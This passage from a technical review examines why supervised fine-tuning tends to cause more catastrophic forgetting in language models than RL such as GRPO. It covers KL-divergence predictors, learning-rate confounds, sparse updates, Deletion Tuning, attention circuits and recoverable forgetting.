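RL loses its advantage in the simulation when the new task is far away. RL also began to cause forgetting as Chen and colleagues increased the distance between the policy's smaller curve and the new mode from 4 to 6. They do not derive the reason, but Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan's analysis suggests one. RL leaves the old curve in place only if almost every sample clearly belongs to one curve or the other. If the new mode stays at 3.5, starting the smaller curve further from it puts that curve closer to the old one. The overlap between the two curves, on a standard scale from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical), would be 0.07 in the original simulation, 0.21 at a distance of 4 and 0.82 at a distance of 6. As the overlap grows, updates meant for one curve would increasingly move the other.

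For a language model, a distant task would be one that it almost never performs correctly by chance. The instruction prompts were not distant in this sense. In a later rerun of the experiment, Llama-3.1-8B satisfied 44% of them before any training, and even Llama-3.2-1B satisfied 29%. RL may protect old abilities less well when the model succeeds much less often.

### What another model's answers change

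Research on individual tokens gives a more direct account of why imitation does damage. *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (2026) compares the tokens in SFT data with those a model generates itself. The model's own tokens are mostly ones to which it assigns high probability, or ones generated when its probability is spread over many options. SFT data also contain many tokens to which the model assigns low probability while assigning high probability to another token. The paper calls these "confident conflicts".

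Suppose a model begins nearly every critique with "This" and gives "Certainly" a probability of 0.01, so that "Certainly" opens about one in a hundred of its own samples. If the larger model always begins with "Certainly", SFT trains on that token in every critique, and each update pushes it up about ten times as hard as a token with a probability of 0.9. The model doesn't need this change to satisfy the constraint. When the researchers ignored the loss on tokens in the lowest 15% for both probability and uncertainty, forgetting almost disappeared, although the rest of the data remained off-policy.

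*Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) proves a related point for a very simple classifier that outputs one token. Two wordings of the right answer earn the same reward, so in this model RL does not favour either. SFT favours whichever wording is in the data, and learning that preference can shift the boundary between right and wrong answers on earlier tasks. This matches Chen and colleagues' finding that imitating correct answers is enough to cause forgetting, but the proof may not extend to models that write whole solutions.

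### The same comparison with gentler SFT

Chen and colleagues tested whether models trained with SFT forgot more only because the updates were too large. They lowered the learning rate for Self-SFT by a factor of ten. The models forgot less, but they no longer reached the same accuracy on the target task, even after ten epochs. The researchers interpreted this as a trade-off inherent in SFT.

In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) reran the Llama experiments on instructions and MMLU and found settings that largely avoid the trade-off. They used the larger model's answers, lowered the learning rate and made the batches smaller, so that the model took more, smaller steps. With 13,000 prompts and two epochs, reducing the batch from 128 examples to 32 raises the number of updates from about 200 to about 800. The table gives their results for instructions, averaged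 over three training runs.

| Model | Method | Learning rate | Batch size | Gain | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | SFT, original settings | 0.00005 | 128 | 22.6 | 25.9 |
| | SFT, gentler settings | 0.000005 | 32 | 18.2 | 1.6 |
| | GRPO | 0.000005 | 32 | 21.4 | 2.0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | SFT, original settings | 0.0001 | 128 | 26.3 | 20.8 |
| | SFT, gentler settings | 0.00002 | 16 | 24.6 | 3.9 |
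| | GRPO | 0.000005 | 32 | 21.6 | 0.3 |

For the 8-billion-parameter model, SFT no longer showed excess forgetting, since the difference between 1.6 and 2.0 points is smaller than the variation between training runs. GRPO still learned about three points more. The gentler SFT matched GRPO's gain on MMLU and raised the average on other tasks by half a point, whereas the original settings had lowered that average by 33 points.

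The "original settings" come from the training script that Chen and colleagues released. For the larger model, the script sets a learning rate of 0.00005, ten times the 0.000005 given in the published appendix. The published result probably used the script's rate, because that rate reproduces a drop close to 27.8 points, while the appendix's rate produced a drop of only 1.6 even with four times as many updates. If so, Chen and colleagues compared SFT with GRPO trained at a much lower learning rate. A difference in rates may also have affected Lai and colleagues' results, since they used 0.00001 for SFT and 0.000001 for GRPO. Slower learning may itself help preserve what a model knows. In *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better*, which used jigsaw puzzles as the new task, SFT learned quickly and forgot prior knowledge, while RL learned more slowly and retained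 it.

The results still support a weaker form of the on-policy explanation. For Llama-3.2-1B, gentler SFT still lowered scores by 3.9 points on instructions and 2.7 on MMLU, while GRPO lowered them by 0.3 and 0.1, even though Joshi and colleagues tuned SFT but not GRPO. They also compared SFT with self-distillation, which is on-policy but uses no reward. The model writes its own answer, and training moves each token's probabilities towards those the model would give if it were also given a reference answer. They used each method to train Qwen2.5-7B on bar-exam questions, with settings chosen to balance gain and retention. SFT lowered the model's MATH score from 72.3% to 52.9%, while self-distillation lowered it only to 70.0% and improved its bar-exam score slightly more.

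But on-policy data did not prevent the same two models from losing about 23 points each on IFEval. At the highest learning rate Joshi and colleagues tried, both methods lowered the average score on tests that require a written response, such as mathematics, code and instruction following, by at least 20 points, whichever task the model was trained on.

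## Distance from the starting model as a predictor of forgetting

Joshi and colleagues' results suggest that neither the training method nor the source of the data settles how much a model forgets. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, propose a predictor that needs neither. They measure how far training has moved the model, using the KL divergence on prompts from the new task:

$$\text{forgetting} \approx f\Big(\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\tau}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot|x))\big]\Big)$$

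Here $\tau$ is the new task, $x$ is one of its prompts, and $f$ is a rising curve that the researchers fit to their results. The starting model $\pi_0$ comes before the trained model $\pi$ in the formula, so responses that the starting model often gave and the trained model rarely gives add heavily to the distance. The formula includes no old task, so if it holds, a developer who trains a model to obey word limits could estimate the damage to other abilities without testing them.

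### Old prompts and new prompts

Earlier researchers had linked forgetting to changes in a model's output on old tasks, a link that is nearly true by definition. *Interference and Retention in Continual Learning* (2026) considers a model whose predictions match an old task's data. Any later rise in the model's loss on that task equals the KL divergence between its old and new predictions on that task.

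Accuracy is less tightly linked, but Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, prove a limit on how much it can change:

$$|\text{change in average reward}| \le B\sqrt{\frac{H}{2}\,\bar{D}}$$

$B$ is the range of the reward, $H$ is the maximum response length in tokens, and $\bar{D}$ is the average divergence per token on old prompts, with the old model as the first argument. With a reward of 0 or 1 and a 500-token limit, accuracy can change by at most 16 points if the divergence is 0.0001 per token. At 0.01, the bound exceeds 100 points and guarantees nothing. A large divergence also doesn't imply a large change in accuracy, since a model can reword all its solutions and still get the same answers.

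Distance measured on new prompts offers no such guarantee. Two trained models could be the same distance from the starting model on the new task, responding identically to every request for a critique in capitals, yet give completely different answers to algebra problems. Luo and colleagues argue that distance on the new task can stand in for distance on an old one only when the tasks are sufficiently close. Shenfeld and colleagues chose the new task because a language model has too many old tasks to measure. Whether this substitute works has to be tested experimentally.

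### Mathematics, chemistry and software tools

Shenfeld and colleagues trained the post-trained version of Qwen2.5-3B on one of three tasks: mathematics problems, chemistry questions or calls to software tools. For RL they used GRPO with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, and no KL penalty. For SFT they used the same prompts with fixed responses. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the mathematics solutions and GPT-4o wrote the chemistry ones, and the researchers kept only the solutions that had the right answer.

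Six benchmarks measured what the models retained: HellaSwag and Winogrande (common sense), TruthfulQA (popular misconceptions), MMLU, IFEval and HumanEval (programming). As RL raised accuracy on the new task, scores on these benchmarks stayed nearly the same. SFT reached similar accuracy on the new task, but the benchmark scores dropped substantially, most sharply after training on mathematics.

This comparison is less affected by the learning-rate problem in Chen and colleagues' larger models. Shenfeld and colleagues trained dozens of models with each method and compared the best trade-offs between performance on old and new tasks. They used overlapping ranges of learning rates, from 0.00001 to 0.00009 for SFT and from 0.00001 to 0.00005 for RL.

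For the language models, a quadratic function of KL divergence accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting ($R^2 = 0.71$). The researchers attribute the rest to noise in their estimates of divergence and accuracy.

The experiments provide little evidence about how instruction training affects mathematics. None of the three training tasks taught models to obey constraints, and IFEval was used only to measure forgetting. None of the six benchmarks is devoted to mathematics. Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that some of the measured forgetting may be a change of format. For example, a model that has learned to write like DeepSeek-R1 would be further from its starting point and might score lower without knowing any less.

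### A small network that tells odd from even

Running RL to completion hundreds of times takes too much compute with a language model, so Shenfeld and colleagues built a small network instead. It assigns one of ten labels to an image of a handwritten digit, and any label with the same parity as the digit counts as correct. For an image of a 4, the labels 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 are all correct. The network can therefore reach perfect accuracy in many ways, much as a language model can write many critiques that obey the same constraints.

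The network was first trained on 500 pictures of digits and 500 of clothes. It was then trained on digits alone and tested to see how much worse it had become at recognising clothes. RL rewarded any even label for an even digit and any odd label for an odd one. One version of SFT labelled every even digit 0 and every odd digit 1, and another used 0 or 4 for even digits and 1 or 5 for odd ones.

The two versions of SFT produced different trade-offs between learning and forgetting. But when forgetting was plotted against divergence, both versions and RL fell on one curve, with an $R^2$ of 0.96. Computing the divergence with the trained network as the first argument gave an $R^2$ of 0.93. Total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability, gave 0.80. No measure of how much the network's weights or internal activations changed exceeded 0.58.

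Lambert's textbook quotes the 0.96 from the small network, but the figure for language models is 0.71. The close fit in the small network is also partly due to the experiment's design. Each method produced about 500 results, counting networks saved partway through training, and the learning rates varied by a factor of more than 300. Training longer or at a higher learning rate tends to increase both distance and forgetting, which would produce a correlation even if neither affected the other. This would less easily explain why different methods followed the same curve.

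The oracle test goes further by changing the distance on purpose. For each picture, the researchers took the network's original probabilities, removed the labels with the wrong parity and rescaled the rest. This gives the distribution over correct labels that is closest to the network's original predictions. After SFT on labels drawn from this distribution, the network forgot less than it did with RL at the same accuracy on digits. In another test, SFT on labels from an RL-trained network matched that network's trade-off between accuracy on digits and forgetting. In this setting, then, SFT causes no extra forgetting if its labels require little unnecessary change.

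### Why rewarded samples keep a model close

Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, A, B and C, and only A and B obey its constraints. RL can raise the probability of answers the model already gives, while SFT may train it on answers from a teacher that always chooses B.

| | Starting model | Correct answers reweighted | Teacher imitated |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (correct) | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0 |
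| B (correct) | 0.10 | 0.17 | 1 |
| C (wrong) | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |
| KL with the trained model first | 0 | 0.51 | 2.30 |

Both trained models are always right. Reweighting divides the probabilities of A and B by 0.6, their combined share at the start, so the divergence from the starting model is ln(1/0.6), or 0.51 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). Imitating the teacher moves all the probability to B, which started at 0.1, so the divergence is ln(1/0.1), or 2.30 nats. Any model that is always right must diverge by at least 0.51 nats. The other 1.79 nats come from no longer answering A, a change the reward did not require.

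The unavoidable part of the distance is larger when the starting model succeeds less often. In the later rerun of Chen and colleagues' experiment, Llama-3.2-1B satisfied 29% of the instruction prompts before training. If it had that chance of success on every prompt, training it to succeed every time would move it at least 1.24 nats from the starting model. For a task on which it succeeded 1% of the time, the minimum would be 4.6 nats under any training method.

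These figures put the trained model first, whereas the forgetting formula puts the starting model first. With the starting model first, both trained models are infinitely far away, because each gives zero probability to an answer that the starting model gave 40% of the time. Real models rarely give any answer zero probability. If the reweighted model kept a 1% chance of C, and the imitator kept a 1% chance each of A and C, the distances would be 1.18 and 3.20 nats, respectively. The ranking is the same in both directions in this example, but a result about one direction may not hold for the other.

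Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, RL ends at the closest policy of all:

$$\pi^\dagger = \arg\min_{\pi\,\in\,P^*\cap\,\Pi}\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

$P^*$ contains every policy that is always right, and $\Pi$ contains every policy that the model can represent. The proof treats RL as two alternating steps. The first step removes the model's wrong answers and rescales the probabilities of the others, as in the table. The second moves the model as close to the resulting distribution as its parameters allow. Repeating these steps leads to $\pi^\dagger$ without any KL penalty.

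The theorem assumes a finite set of answers and a reward of 0 or 1. The model must belong to an exponential family, a class of distributions with convenient geometry, and must give every answer some probability. The family must also contain a policy that is always right, and the errors in the second step must add up to a finite total. Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that neural networks do not generally have the required geometry. Two of the assumptions also conflict if taken literally, since a policy that gives every answer some probability can approach perfect accuracy but cannot reach it when some answers are wrong.

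Ordinary RL also takes small steps without completing either stage of the proof, and this changes the result. In a model with a separate adjustable score for each of A, B and C, the first update raises A's score five times as much as B's, because A comes up five times as often. By the time the model is right 99% of the time, A comes up about 33 times as often as B. The model is then 0.55 nats from its starting point, compared with 0.46 for exact reweighting to the same accuracy. RL therefore ends up slightly farther from the start than the closest solution, but still much closer than imitation.

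Shenfeld and colleagues compared four methods on the chemistry questions to find out which feature of RL matters in practice. GRPO and a version of REINFORCE that ignored wrong answers were on-policy, meaning they learned from the model's current responses. SFT and SimPO used fixed responses, and SimPO also lowered the probability of wrong answers from another model. The on-policy methods stayed closer to the starting model and forgot less. SimPO behaved like SFT, so lowering the probability of wrong answers did not by itself protect old abilities.

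Training on on-policy data can still move a model far from its starting point. In *Denser ≠ Better*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics, science, tool use and coding in turn, using either GRPO or self-distillation, the on-policy method that Joshi and colleagues compared with SFT. With self-distillation, the model's AIME score reached 56.4% after the first stage, ahead of GRPO's 44.7%, but ended at 34.4%. Its tool-use score fell from 48.9% before training to 9.9% at the end. GRPO finished above the starting model in every category. Self-distillation also changed the model's parameters and responses more than GRPO did, which fits the view that distance matters more than where the data came from.

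### The distances after instruction training

Chen and colleagues ran the most relevant test, because one of their training tasks was following instructions. They estimated the divergence in the same direction as Shenfeld and colleagues, using 100 held-out examples for each task. The table shows the divergence, followed by the average drop on other tasks in points.

| Model | Method | Instructions | MMLU | Countdown |
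|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | GRPO | 2.6 / 1.6 | 4.1 / 0.3 | 70.6 / −0.6 |
| | Self-SFT | 52.4 / 6.9 | 39.3 / 34.6 | 796.7 / 25.3 |
| | SFT | 61.1 / 26.2 | 48.4 / 28.9 | 1,254.7 / 24.2 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | GRPO | 1.5 / 0.6 | 0.4 / 0.5 | 34.9 / 0.9 |
| | Self-SFT | 25.0 / 3.0 | 3.0 / 14.0 | 896.1 / 19.5 |
| | SFT | 47.8 / 6.2 | 9.2 / 11.9 | 846.6 / 29.5 |

For instructions, the distance ranks all six models correctly, even across the two model families. It predicts the size of the drop much less well. From Self-SFT to SFT, Llama's divergence rises by 17%, while its drop almost quadruples.

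The ranking fails on the other two tasks, where the version that moved further forgot less in all four comparisons between SFT and Self-SFT. Comparing different models can be even more misleading. Llama lost 0.3 points after GRPO moved it by 4.1 on MMLU, while Qwen lost 14.0 points after Self-SFT moved it by only 3.0.

Across all 18 results, Chen and colleagues report a correlation of 0.52 between distance and forgetting, so a straight line would account for only 27% of the variation. The correlation is weak largely because the results combine different tasks. The SFT models trained on Countdown have divergences of around 800 or more, yet their drops are similar to some of those after training on MMLU. Within a single task, the correlations calculated from the table are 0.75 for instructions and 0.90 for each of the other tasks. Each is based on only six models and is high largely because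 of the wide gap between GRPO and both kinds of SFT. A developer could reasonably use distance to compare training runs on the same instructions, but a safe limit found on one task would be of little use on another.

Divergences in the hundreds are almost certainly totals over whole responses rather than averages per token. If so, longer responses increase the distance even when the average divergence per token stays the same.

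Self-SFT is also difficult for the theory to explain. It trains on correct answers sampled from the starting model, which follow exactly the reweighted distribution in the worked example, so it should end up as close as possible to the start. But after instruction training, Llama's divergence was 20 times as large with Self-SFT as with GRPO. The ideal target alone therefore cannot explain why GRPO stayed so much closer. One possible reason for the gap is that Self-SFT made two passes over at most five answers per prompt. The model may have learned their particular wording and become less likely to give other acceptable responses.

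In *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*, Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal (2026) tested the predictor on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They trained both on documents containing new facts, using several forms of fine-tuning, and then measured forgetting on IFEval and a set of hard mathematics problems. The eight correlations between divergence and forgetting ranged from −0.55 to 0.54, with five positive and three negative. Each correlation was calculated from six models, so it would have to reach about 0.81 to be statistically significant. The test also included no models trained by RL, which are the low-divergence models in the other comparisons. The results don't support the formula, but the test is too small to refute it.

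### Prediction and cause

Distance can predict forgetting without causing it. The oracle test is the best evidence for a causal role, because the researchers changed the labels and forgetting fell. But choosing labels that the network already favours changes the final distance and also avoids the low-probability targets that cause the largest parameter updates, and those updates might cause the forgetting. The test also used a network with only ten possible outputs, and nobody in these studies repeated it with written responses.

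A KL penalty limits distance from the starting model more directly, but it has shown little benefit. Chen and colleagues found it mostly unnecessary for preventing forgetting. Luo and colleagues found that the penalty in GRPO did not reduce forgetting in models that handle images and text, and slowed the learning of new tasks. When Padmanabhan and colleagues added a penalty to SFT on news-style documents, Qwen2.5-7B's score on hard mathematics still fell from 49.9% to 27.6%, compared with 24.5% without the penalty.

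These results are evidence that the penalty does not reliably prevent forgetting, but they do not show that distance is irrelevant. GRPO penalizes the divergence with the trained model first, whereas the formula puts the starting model first. The penalty may also have little effect when RL already keeps the model close to the starting model.

A trained model has a single distance on the new task, so distance also cannot show whether reasoning will change more or less than the model's other abilities. After ordinary fine-tuning on the news-style documents, Qwen2.5-7B lost 25.4 points on hard mathematics and 14.9 on IFEval, but it lost only 1.4 on BBH and gained 0.9 on MuSR, another reasoning test. Padmanabhan and colleagues found that the abilities that the developers' post-training had improved most tended to fall most later. The correlation between the earlier gain and the later loss was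 between 0.83 and 0.98 for three models and 0.56 for a fourth.

Wang and colleagues saw a similar spread after self-distillation on mathematics, with a single model gaining 10.4 points on MATH-500 but losing 4.2 on GPQA and 7.1 on logic puzzles. Two instruction-trained models equally far from their starting points could therefore have very different mathematics scores.

Shenfeld and colleagues say they cannot yet explain how a larger shift on the new task disrupts old knowledge. In the digit network, they found that training steps which caused a larger shift also tended to change the weights in a direction that made the network worse at recognising clothes. Both effects could come from changes to parameters that the two tasks share. The total size of the change to the weights predicted forgetting much less well than divergence did, so the harm would have to depend more on which parameters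 change, and in which direction, than on how much they change overall.

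## What changes inside the model

Several teams have examined single weights, or groups of components that work together, to find the changes that cause forgetting in trained models. They trained their models on mathematics, science or facts, so the results apply to instruction training only by analogy.

### Few changed weights

Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared each weight in published models before and after training. They counted a weight as unchanged if its two values differed by no more than 0.00001, and called the unchanged share the sparsity of the update. For RL, sparsity ranged from 68.5%, in a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model trained with GRPO, to 96.0%. For SFT, it was only 6% to 15%. The RL changes were spread across nearly every matrix in the model rather than concentrated in a few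 layers.

The number of weights that changed depended more on the source of the data than on the algorithm. SFT on a model's own correct answers left 91.2% of the weights unchanged, while DPO on responses unlike the model's own left less than 8% unchanged. Removing the KL penalty from GRPO lowered the unchanged share only from 69.8% to 68.8%. This resembles Chen and colleagues' finding that RL protects old abilities mainly through on-policy data. Mukherjee and colleagues suggest that RL may preserve abilities because it changes fewer weights.

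However, much of the sparsity may come from rounding. All of these models store their weights in bfloat16, a number format with only two or three significant digits. A weight near 0.01 has to move by about 0.00003 before it rounds to a different value. At a learning rate of 0.000001, which is common in RL, one training step moves a weight by roughly 0.000001. If the software rounds after every step, the weight returns to its old value each time. SFT often uses a rate of about 0.00005, which is large enough for a single step to change the stored value.

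Shenfeld and colleagues found that rounding explained the sparsity in their RL runs. When they repeated the training with 32-bit numbers, the models performed identically but the updates were no longer sparse, so sparsity can't reliably predict forgetting. The size of the changes didn't reliably predict it either, since the researchers saw large changes without forgetting and forgetting after small changes.

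### Deleting weights instead of adjusting them

A more direct test compares methods that change similar numbers of weights. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Deleting Weights in LLM Post-Training*, introduced a method called Deletion Tuning, which changes a model only by setting some of its weights to zero. It works on the MLP (multilayer perceptron), the part of each layer that processes tokens one at a time, and on just one of the MLP's three matrices. Each weight $W$ in that matrix gets a trainable number $G$, and during training the model uses

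$$\widetilde{W} = W \cdot \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha G}}$$

As training proceeds, $\alpha$ rises from 1,000 to 10,000 and pushes the fraction towards 0 or 1. For $G = 0.001$ it rises from 0.73 to 0.99995, and for $G = -0.001$ it falls from 0.27 to 0.00005. The finished model contains only the weights with a positive $G$. The deleted weights made up less than 0.05% of all the model's weights in these experiments.

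The team trained Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters on GSM8K, using GRPO without a KL penalty. Deletion Tuning raised the largest model's accuracy from 60.3% to 83.6%, while full fine-tuning, which can change every weight, raised it to 83.2%. On the smallest model, Deletion Tuning reached 54.4%, compared with 60.5% for full fine-tuning.

The methods differed more on the six older tasks that Shenfeld and colleagues had used. Under Deletion Tuning, the average score stayed within one point of its starting level throughout training. Full fine-tuning ended 1.3 to 3.1 points below that level. Scores fell by up to 5.4 points under LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and adds a small trainable correction to each matrix, and random sparse tuning, which trains a random 1% or 0.05% of the weights.

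Full fine-tuning here is ordinary RL on the model's own responses, so training on such on-policy data does not guarantee that a model keeps its abilities. If Lu and colleagues used the full benchmarks, the average of the six scores has a standard error of about 0.8 points. The 1.3-point loss could therefore be due to chance, but the losses of 3.1 and 5.4 points probably are not.

Training only a few weights did not guarantee that the model retained older tasks either. The sparser version of random tuning trained 0.05% of the weights, about as many as Deletion Tuning removed (0.035% to 0.046%), yet it did not protect those tasks in the same way. Lu and colleagues take this as a sign that deletion itself keeps forgetting low. But the two methods also differ in how far they can move a weight. Deleting a weight of 0.01 changes it by only 0.01, while the sparser random tuning used a learning rate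 of 0.001, at which a weight could move that far in about ten of the 348 training steps. Random tuning also changed weights in every part of the model, while deletion changed one matrix per layer. Random tuning may have done more harm because its changes were larger.

Deletion Tuning also kept the model close to its starting point on the new task, with a KL divergence of at most 0.05, consistent with the KL law. The law fit the other methods less well. Full fine-tuning produced a KL divergence of 1.5 in the 8-billion-parameter model, but no model lost more than 3.1 points under that method. The run that lost 5.4 points had a divergence of at most 1.3.

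### The same mathematics problems under RL and SFT

The location of the changed weights might be a better guide than their number. Rajani, Gema and colleagues (2025) examined this in *Scalpel vs. Hammer* by training OLMo-2-7B-Instruct, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, on school mathematics problems. They trained one version with GRPO and others with SFT on solutions that DeepSeek-R1 had written for the same problems. The last column shows an SFT version in which they froze the MLPs in the middle layers so that training could not change them.

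| Benchmark (%) | Start | GRPO | SFT, one pass | SFT, three passes | SFT, MLPs frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 35 | 40 | 32 | 42 | 42 |
| GSM8K | 80 | 78 | 73 | 56 | 64 |
| MMLU | 62 | 59 | 57 | 58 | 57 |
| MMLU-Pro | 18 | 17 | 19 | 18 | 15 |
| GPQA Diamond | 27 | 28 | 25 | 25 | 36 |
| IFEval (prompts) | 68 | 47 | 22 | 33 | 36 |

RL lowered MMLU scores by about three points and SFT by four or five. MMLU has over 14,000 questions, so a three-point loss is well outside the noise. SFT lowered GSM8K scores much more, by 24 points after three passes, even though the training consisted entirely of mathematics.

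Rajani and colleagues describe RL's losses outside mathematics as slight, but the IFEval score fell by 21 points. In the comparisons by Huan and colleagues and in *The Reasoning Trap*, RL on reasoning changed IFEval scores by less than three points. The test prompt may explain part of the larger drop. It included an instruction to put the reasoning and the answer between separate markers, which GRPO had rewarded the model for doing. Any reasoning left in the response can break one of IFEval's constraints.

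SFT and GRPO both changed the attention mechanism's query and key matrices most, whereas Hindsight Instruction Replay had mainly changed the value matrices. SFT's changes were roughly 40 to 50 times as large as GRPO's. Its learning rate was also 50 times as high, which could account for nearly all of the difference, and Rajani and colleagues acknowledge this as a limitation. They tried raising GRPO's learning rate to close the gap, but training became unstable.

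SFT also changed the MLPs in the middle layers more than those in the early layers. Earlier research had linked these middle MLPs to stored facts, so the team suspected that SFT had overwritten some of the model's knowledge. They tested this by freezing the middle MLPs, but scores did not improve on the two benchmarks where freezing should have helped most. MMLU stayed at 57%, and MMLU-Pro fell to 15%. GPQA Diamond rose by 11 points compared with ordinary SFT, but that test has only 198 questions, and the other versions scored close to the 25% expected from guessing. The gain is about 2.4 standard errors, which is weak evidence because it is the most favourable of several comparisons.

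In the reverse experiment, SFT could change only the query and key matrices, and the model then scored 56% on MMLU and 26% on IFEval. Freezing part of a model therefore did not reliably preserve its abilities. Rajani and colleagues suggest that frozen weights may become less useful when the weights around them change.

### Do the old circuits survive?

That explanation concerns how components work together rather than single weights. A circuit is a set of a model's components that together produce a particular behaviour. Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, tried to measure how much of a circuit survives training. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on chemistry questions and looked at its attention heads. The model has 576 heads, with several in each layer running the attention mechanism side by side.

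To find the circuit, they ran the model on pairs of questions that differ in one respect. For example, the second question might swap the order of the options so that the right answer changes from B to C. They then blended each head's output on the first question with its output on the second:

$$\tilde{a}_h = (1-m_h)\,a_h^{\text{first}} + m_h\,a_h^{\text{second}}$$

A search adjusts the values $m_h$, which lie between 0 and 1, until the model answers C to the first question. A penalty keeps the number of swapped heads small. The selected heads form the circuit.

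The starting model's circuit had 297 heads. A new search after SFT found 265 heads, including 52% of the original ones. The search after RL found 296, including 68% of the originals. Much of this overlap would be expected by chance, since a random choice of 265 heads out of 576 would include about 46% of the original circuit, and a random choice of 296 would include about 51%. The overlap was 17 percentage points above chance after RL, but only six after SFT.

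The masks give causal evidence about which heads affect the chemistry answers, because swapping a head's output changes what the model writes. The link between circuits and forgetting is only a correlation. The RL model kept more of its circuit and more of its older abilities, but the team did not restore the lost heads to see whether the abilities returned. The circuit is also the one used for chemistry questions, while the forgetting concerns common sense, factual accuracy, programming and instruction following, which may depend on other heads.

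Rojas Nunez and colleagues started RL from the SFT model, so their result describes SFT followed by RL, not RL alone. Neither method changed the most important heads more than the rest; the correlation between a head's importance and the change in its mask was −0.13 for SFT and 0.02 for RL. The RL model had the larger KL divergence from the starting model but still forgot less, which counts against output distance as a full explanation.

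*Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* studies a related idea, that RL mostly reuses what a model already has. The researchers looked for directions in a base model's internal activity that trigger particular reasoning behaviours, and trained a classifier to determine when to apply them. Adding these directions to the base model's activity, without changing its weights, recovered about 76% of the accuracy gap between it and an RL-trained version. For versions trained by SFT on another model's reasoning, the same method recovered only 11%. This fits the circuit results, but the study concerns how models gain reasoning ability and does not measure what they forget.

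### How correct examples can teach the wrong thing

*Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* describes how a teacher's preferred wording can cause errors in a very small model that answers each prompt with a single word.

Suppose two numbers describe each prompt. The first, $s$, is positive if the right answer is affirmative and negative otherwise. The second, $c$, describes the context, such as the subject of the question, and does not affect the answer. The model can affirm with "yes" or "correct" and deny with "no" or "wrong". It scores each word and writes the one with the highest score. At the start, "yes" and "correct" both score $s$, while "no" and "wrong" both score $-s$, so the model is always right.

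Now a teacher demonstrates a new task in which $c$ is usually around 2. Its answers are always right, but it writes "yes" instead of "correct" for every positive answer, while using "no" and "wrong" equally often for negative ones. Each SFT update adds a multiple of the prompt's numbers, including the irrelevant $c$, to the weights of the demonstrated word and subtracts multiples of them from the weights of the other words. This raises the weight on $c$ for "yes" and lowers it for "correct". For simplicity, suppose the scores become $s + 0.2c$ for "yes" and $s - 0.2c$ for "correct", and the other scores don't change. The table shows an old prompt with $s = -0.1$ and $c = 2$, for which the right answer is negative.

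| Word | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| "yes" | −0.1 | 0.3 |
| "correct" | −0.1 | −0.5 |
| "no" | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| "wrong" | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The model now wrongly writes "yes". If $c$ were −2, "correct" would have the highest score instead, at 0.3. Only the highest score counts, and one affirmative word's score rises whenever $c$ is not zero, so the teacher's preference for a word has become a bias towards an affirmative answer.

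RL rewards both affirmative words equally, so no such bias develops if the model starts out equally likely to write either. The paper proves that RL then keeps perfect accuracy on both tasks, while SFT makes errors on both for at least part of training. In simulations with eight tasks in sequence, SFT forgot at every learning rate tried. As the theory predicts, the gap between SFT and RL disappeared when the teachers had no preferred words or when the context averaged zero, provided that the updates averaged over very many prompts. With only 25 prompts per task, RL also made errors, though fewer than SFT.

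The result is narrow even for single-word answers. The model is linear, and its tasks all share the same rule for right and wrong. In theory, further SFT in small enough steps also undoes the damage, bringing the errors on both tasks back to zero. Real models already prefer some wordings to others, and RL would strengthen those preferences because it changes a word's score in proportion to the word's probability.

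Instruction training also departs from the theory because its reward often depends on style. For example, a check for capital letters gives "YES" a reward of 1 and "yes" a reward of 0. RL on constraints must therefore teach some preferences about form, and the proof does not guarantee that these preferences leave other answers unchanged. RL's advantage over SFT would be limited to wording that the constraints don't specify.

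### Lost knowledge or lost access

In the example with four words, the model still ranks "no" above "correct" after training. It retains some of its earlier knowledge but no longer outputs the answer. A benchmark records the same failure whether training has erased an ability or only made it harder to access. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, credit Kotha and colleagues (2024) with showing that a different prompt can restore abilities a model seemed to have lost. Zheng and colleagues (2025) found that brief training on a few old examples can also restore them, and called the effect spurious forgetting.

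Palit and colleagues trained a model on invented biographies of two groups of people, A and B, until it could recall facts about all of them, such as their hometowns. They then trained it on new people whose answers overlapped only with those of group B. Recall of group A collapsed, partly recovered even though the model never saw group A again, and then slowly declined. When the new answers overlapped with those of both groups, recall of both declined slowly from the start.

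A simplified model of memory explains the collapse. It represents the person in each fact $i$ by a vector

$$k_i = \sqrt{\alpha}\,\mu + \sqrt{1-\alpha}\,e_i$$

where $\mu$ is a part that all facts share, $e_i$ is a part specific to that fact, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between them. An update for a new person acts partly on the shared part and so moves the internal states of all the old facts in the same direction.

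Suppose group A live in Japan, and group B and all the new people live in France. Early training makes the model favor French cities for everyone. When asked about someone from Osaka, it names a French city, but it may still rank Osaka first among Japanese cities. In the simplified model, most facts about group A kept this ranking even at the lowest point of the collapse.

Recovery depends on normalization, which rescales each internal state to a fixed length. A larger common shift therefore leaves a smaller part to identify the individual. At first this obscures only the old facts, because the model has not yet learned the new people, but later it obscures the new facts too. Training then reduces the shift, and the old facts become readable again. Meanwhile, small changes specific to each fact keep accumulating and cause the lasting decline.

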